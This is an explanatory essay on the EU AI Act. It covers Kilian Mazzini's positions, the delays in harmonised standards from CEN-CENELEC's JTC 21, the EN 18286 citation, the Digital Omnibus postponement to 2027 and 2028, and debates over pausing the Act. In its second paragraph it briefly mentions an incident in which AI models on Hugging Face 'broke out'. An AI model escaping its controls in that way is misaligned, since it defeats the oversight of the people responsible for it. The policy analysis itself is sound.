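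Going slowly also has drawbacks. A patient or benefits claimant harmed by an AI system in a sector not yet covered would have to rely on older laws. Separate sector rules could make enforcement less consistent, as the division between banks and other lenders already does. The exemption for small firms is risky too, since a company with five employees can sell a biased CV tool to hundreds of employers. Mazzini concedes that small companies can build harmful systems, but thinks the rules could be proportionate without sacrificing safety.

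His proposal has a larger gap for general-purpose models. A short list of high-risk uses would spare the AI Office much of its hardest work, but it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were not being used for anything on such a list when they broke out. Mazzini made the proposal more than a year before that incident.

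## What happens when the standards are late, and did Mazzini want the Act stopped?

The AI Act applies even if the standards are late, but providers then have to work out for themselves what its general requirements mean in practice. In September 2025, Mazzini called on the EU to stop the Act or change it substantially. His reported reason was that legislators had rushed the law after ChatGPT appeared, not that the standards were late.

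### Why the design needs standards

In his mid-2024 interview with Samila, Mazzini explained his design by saying that the Act tries to balance safety and innovation "by relying on standards, rather than entering into technical details". Companies can then develop their own solutions, as long as they meet the requirements. He also said that technology moves faster than legislation and that the Act had taken three years to negotiate.

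He had defended this choice in Geneva on 29 April 2024, also as an official. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Session-Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024), he said that the high-risk requirements were partly abstract on purpose, so that the law would stay usable as AI changed. He added that too much of the Act's other vagueness came from the negotiations. He expected small and medium-sized companies to comply mainly by using standards.

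The law leaves a lot open, including how accurate a high-risk system must be. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. A CV tool that rejects everyone is right about 900 people, so it is 90% accurate but useless. A tool that selects 80 of the suitable people and 70 unsuitable ones makes 90 mistakes, so it is 91% accurate. Its accuracy is almost the same, but it finds most of the suitable candidates.

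A standard could require the provider to report the share of suitable applicants the tool finds, to measure it on data that was not used to develop the tool, and to repeat the test for groups such as older applicants. An inspector can check whether the provider has done those things. Without a standard, the inspector and the provider may disagree about what "appropriate" means.

The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a page of questions and answers, explains how a standard gets legal force. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, and JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft. After CEN-CENELEC publishes a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses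 of the standard correspond to which legal requirements.

A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply only from that point. An authority that thinks the CV tool is too inaccurate then has to prove it, rather than the provider having to prove that the tool is accurate enough. The presumption covers only the requirements the standard covers, so following a standard on accuracy would not help a company whose training data are biased.

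### Complying without a standard

Standards are voluntary, so a provider can always argue that its system meets the law without following them. The company that makes the CV tool would choose its own accuracy measures, run the tests, and explain in its technical documentation why the results are good enough. An authority might reject that explanation after the tool is on sale, when changing it costs more.

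Large companies can pay lawyers and engineers to build that case. In the Brighteye interview published on 11 March 2025, after he had left the Commission, Mazzini told Spence that start-ups and smaller HR technology firms may struggle with the requirements, "especially in the absence of harmonised standards". He also questioned whether the requirements were specific enough for so many different uses. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) also treat standards as central to efficient compliance. They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, and looked especially at how start-ups and small firms were coping with the planned standards.

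Existing international standards can only partly replace the late ones. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps a company set up a management system for AI, but the Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. A company can still use the standard to organise its work, but this does not give it a presumption of compliance.

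Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules, if the standards organisations do not deliver on time and no harmonised standard is likely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. Following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. No common specification under the Act is known so far, and writing one would require the technical experts that Mazzini says regulators lack.

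Missing standards have greater consequences for biometric systems because they also change who assesses those systems under Article 43. The table compares a CV tool with software that recognises emotions from video for market research.

| What the provider can apply | CV tool | Emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards, in full | Self-assessment, with a presumption of compliance | Choice between self-assessment and a notified body |
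| Common specifications, in full | Self-assessment, with a presumption of compliance | Choice between self-assessment and a notified body |
| Standards, in part | Self-assessment, with a presumption only for the part covered | Notified body |
| Neither | Self-assessment, with no presumption | Notified body |

The rule on biometrics makes sense because, without a published standard written by others, a provider assessing itself would have to set its own criteria and then judge whether it had met them. The maker of a CV tool is still allowed to do this. The legislators explained in recital 125 that outside certifiers' experience was in product safety, so they limited outside assessment of other systems, at least at first.

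A notified body does not solve the whole problem either, because it must judge "appropriate" accuracy from the same general wording as the provider. Two bodies could reach different conclusions about similar products.

### From the 2023 request to the first standard

The Commission tried to start early. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. According to AI Standards Hub's *European AI standardisation in the context of the EU AI Act* (2023), the Commission published a draft request for standards in December 2022. The formal request followed in May 2023, a year before legislators adopted the Act.

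Mazzini said in Geneva that the Commission normally waits for the final law before requesting standards, but had acted sooner because it knew the work would take time. He expected things to "be in place" by the time the high-risk rules applied, which then meant August 2026. A drawback of starting early was that the experts were drafting for a law that Parliament and the Council were still changing. The Commission later amended its request.

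Mazzini is not known to have named CEN-CENELEC or publicly blamed it for the delay. In Geneva he spoke of "European standardization organizations", and in his August 2025 slides he mentioned harmonised standards without saying who writes them.

CEN-CENELEC was aiming for August 2025, which would have left a year for citation and for companies to adapt, but it missed that target. In slides for a meeting in Copenhagen, JTC 21 chair Sebastian Hallensleben (2025) attributed the delay partly to the need for compromise and timely consensus, and to a complicated relationship with international standards in both content and timing. He also called for more secretarial help from national standards bodies.

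From 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups for final comments. Each draft would still go to a public enquiry, but if the result was positive, CEN-CENELEC would publish the standard without a formal vote.

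According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee objected that the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Their concern is supported by the fact that if CEN-CENELEC skips the vote, it will address comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. If a consumer group pointed out that a draft lets providers report overall accuracy alone, as in the example of the tool that rejects everyone, national members could still approve the draft, and the correction would have to wait for the next version.

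The Commission's review offers some protection because the Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, though refusing would cause another delay. Hallensleben's slides from 19 November also show time set aside in the second quarter of 2026 for working in feedback, so the committee apparently did not plan to leave every comment for the next version.

At the same Copenhagen meeting, the Commission pressed for delivery of the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption of the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October.

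EN 18286 helps providers meet Article 17, but CEN-CENELEC overstates its effect when it writes in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything". The maker of the CV tool can use the standard to organise its governance, documentation and control of the tool over its lifetime, but it does not settle how accurate the tool must be or how to test its data. It also does not exempt the maker of emotion recognition software from using a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for the system itself.

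The Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. EN 18286 is the only standard known to have been cited under the Act by early December 2026. Mazzini's slides also list standards for general-purpose models among the follow-up tasks, but the ten areas concern only high-risk systems.

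The process has drawn complaints about openness as well as speed. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters because the choices are partly political. For example, experts who decide how a company must test a hiring tool also influence which unfair rejections the company will notice.

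Small companies have less say in those choices. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies, and a start-up can rarely spare an engineer for years of meetings. Mazzini told Samila that the Commission and member states would need to offer training and dedicated channels so that smaller firms could take part. The Commission does fund some participation through its StandICT programme, which has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts for work on digital standards in general, or less than €8,000 each on average.

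### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were delayed by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed by a year to 2 August 2028. The requirements for risk management, data and human oversight stayed in place, and the transparency rules still began to apply on 2 August 2026.

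Without the Omnibus, what Mazzini expected in April 2024 would have turned out wrong. By 2 August 2026, CEN-CENELEC had published one standard, and the Commission had not yet cited it.

The new dates may give companies just enough time. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If CEN-CENELEC publishes the remaining standards by the end of 2026 and the Commission reviews them at the same speed, citations will follow around the end of March 2027. Makers of CV tools would then have eight months to adapt. Further delays would shorten that period, and the Commission may need longer to review several standards at once.

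The Commission originally proposed letting the rules start earlier if it confirmed that standards or other aids were available. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around them, but the rules will apply in December 2027 even if some standards are still missing.

The delay also leaves job applicants less protected, because the provider of a biased tool does not have to meet the Act's requirements for data or accuracy until December 2027.

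### What Mazzini told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung

In a 12 September 2025 interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a Zurich newspaper, Mazzini called for more than a delay to the Act. Garicano's essay for Silicon Continent quotes the interview in English. Mazzini wanted the EU to "stop it and undo what already applies—or change it substantially". He said he now doubted whether the EU should regulate AI technology at all, and that closing specific gaps in the law would have been better than "one big throw".

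The first option would have gone beyond a pause by undoing rules that already applied. The Act's bans had applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August. Those rules do not depend on CEN-CENELEC's work, so late standards cannot be the only reason for the demand. The second option, substantial change, would still have left the EU with an AI law.

Mazzini's explanation was that ChatGPT's arrival had created "enormous time pressure" and fed "apocalyptic scenarios", and that everyone wanted to pass a law quickly, before the terms of the Commission and Parliament ended in 2024. According to Garicano, legislators added the rules on models but did not adapt the risk categories, which had been designed before generative AI.

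He had made a similar complaint months earlier. TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*, an excerpt from the January 2025 issue of the Taiwanese magazine Global Views Monthly, reports him saying that political pressure and the parliamentary timetable had led to hasty drafting. He admitted that some provisions puzzled him when he reread them. The article's example is what counts as a "safety component" of a product, which helps decide whether a system is high-risk. Technical standards would not settle that question, because they explain how to meet the requirements, not which systems the law covers.

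Mazzini's position had hardened since he left office. In Geneva in April 2024, he said that every regulation is a burden, but that the EU had chosen to accept this one to keep AI safe and prevent discrimination. In March 2025, he still saw sound reasons for treating recruitment tools as high-risk, but six months later he questioned the whole project.

The rush after ChatGPT is a better argument for rewriting the rules on models than for stopping the whole Act. Garicano points out that the high-risk categories predate ChatGPT, and they come from Mazzini's own draft. Mazzini can answer that the negotiations expanded them and added obligations, as he has often complained. But his design relied on standards from the beginning, and that reliance caused much of the trouble with the high-risk rules.

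### Would a pause have helped?

Others were asking for less. On 16 September 2025, four days after the interview, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi urged the EU to pause the high-risk rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR* that Draghi warned that legal uncertainty was slowing the use of AI and raising costs for European firms. Businesses had asked for a two-year delay.

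The Commission refused a general pause on 22 September. Yvo Volman, its director for data, told a parliamentary committee that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table", as reported by Kroet in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. He said the Commission was concentrating on making the rules work in practice. Two months later, it proposed the postponement, which was roughly what Draghi had asked for but not what Mazzini had. The Commission had retreated on the high-risk rules, but this did not contradict Volman, because the bans and the rules on models stayed in force.

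Fredrik Erixon of the think tank ECIPE responded to Mazzini's interview. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, he argues that the law needs improvement and that a pause would only postpone it. He also disagrees that the rules on general-purpose models are the main problem, because he sees faults in the Act's basic legal concepts. He thinks the EU should review all its laws on data and AI together.

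Erixon nevertheless accepts that more time could let officials develop clearer standards and guidance. The accuracy requirement will have the same wording in December 2027 as in 2024, but a company with a cited standard will know much better how to meet it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses the standards' timeline, but also their complexity, their accessibility and who takes part in writing them. Extra time alone would not fix those other problems.

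Criticism of the delay continued after it became law. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes in the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels had only given itself more time. Before the Omnibus, The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) had argued that the Act needs ways to track its effects and change course.

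Mazzini explained in Geneva that the Commission can add or remove high-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III without a new law, which he saw as a way to keep the Act up to date. Garicano thinks the Commission could suspend large parts of the Act by reclassifying systems. But under Article 7, it can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. So the Commission could not drop recruitment tools from the list just because the standard on accuracy was late.
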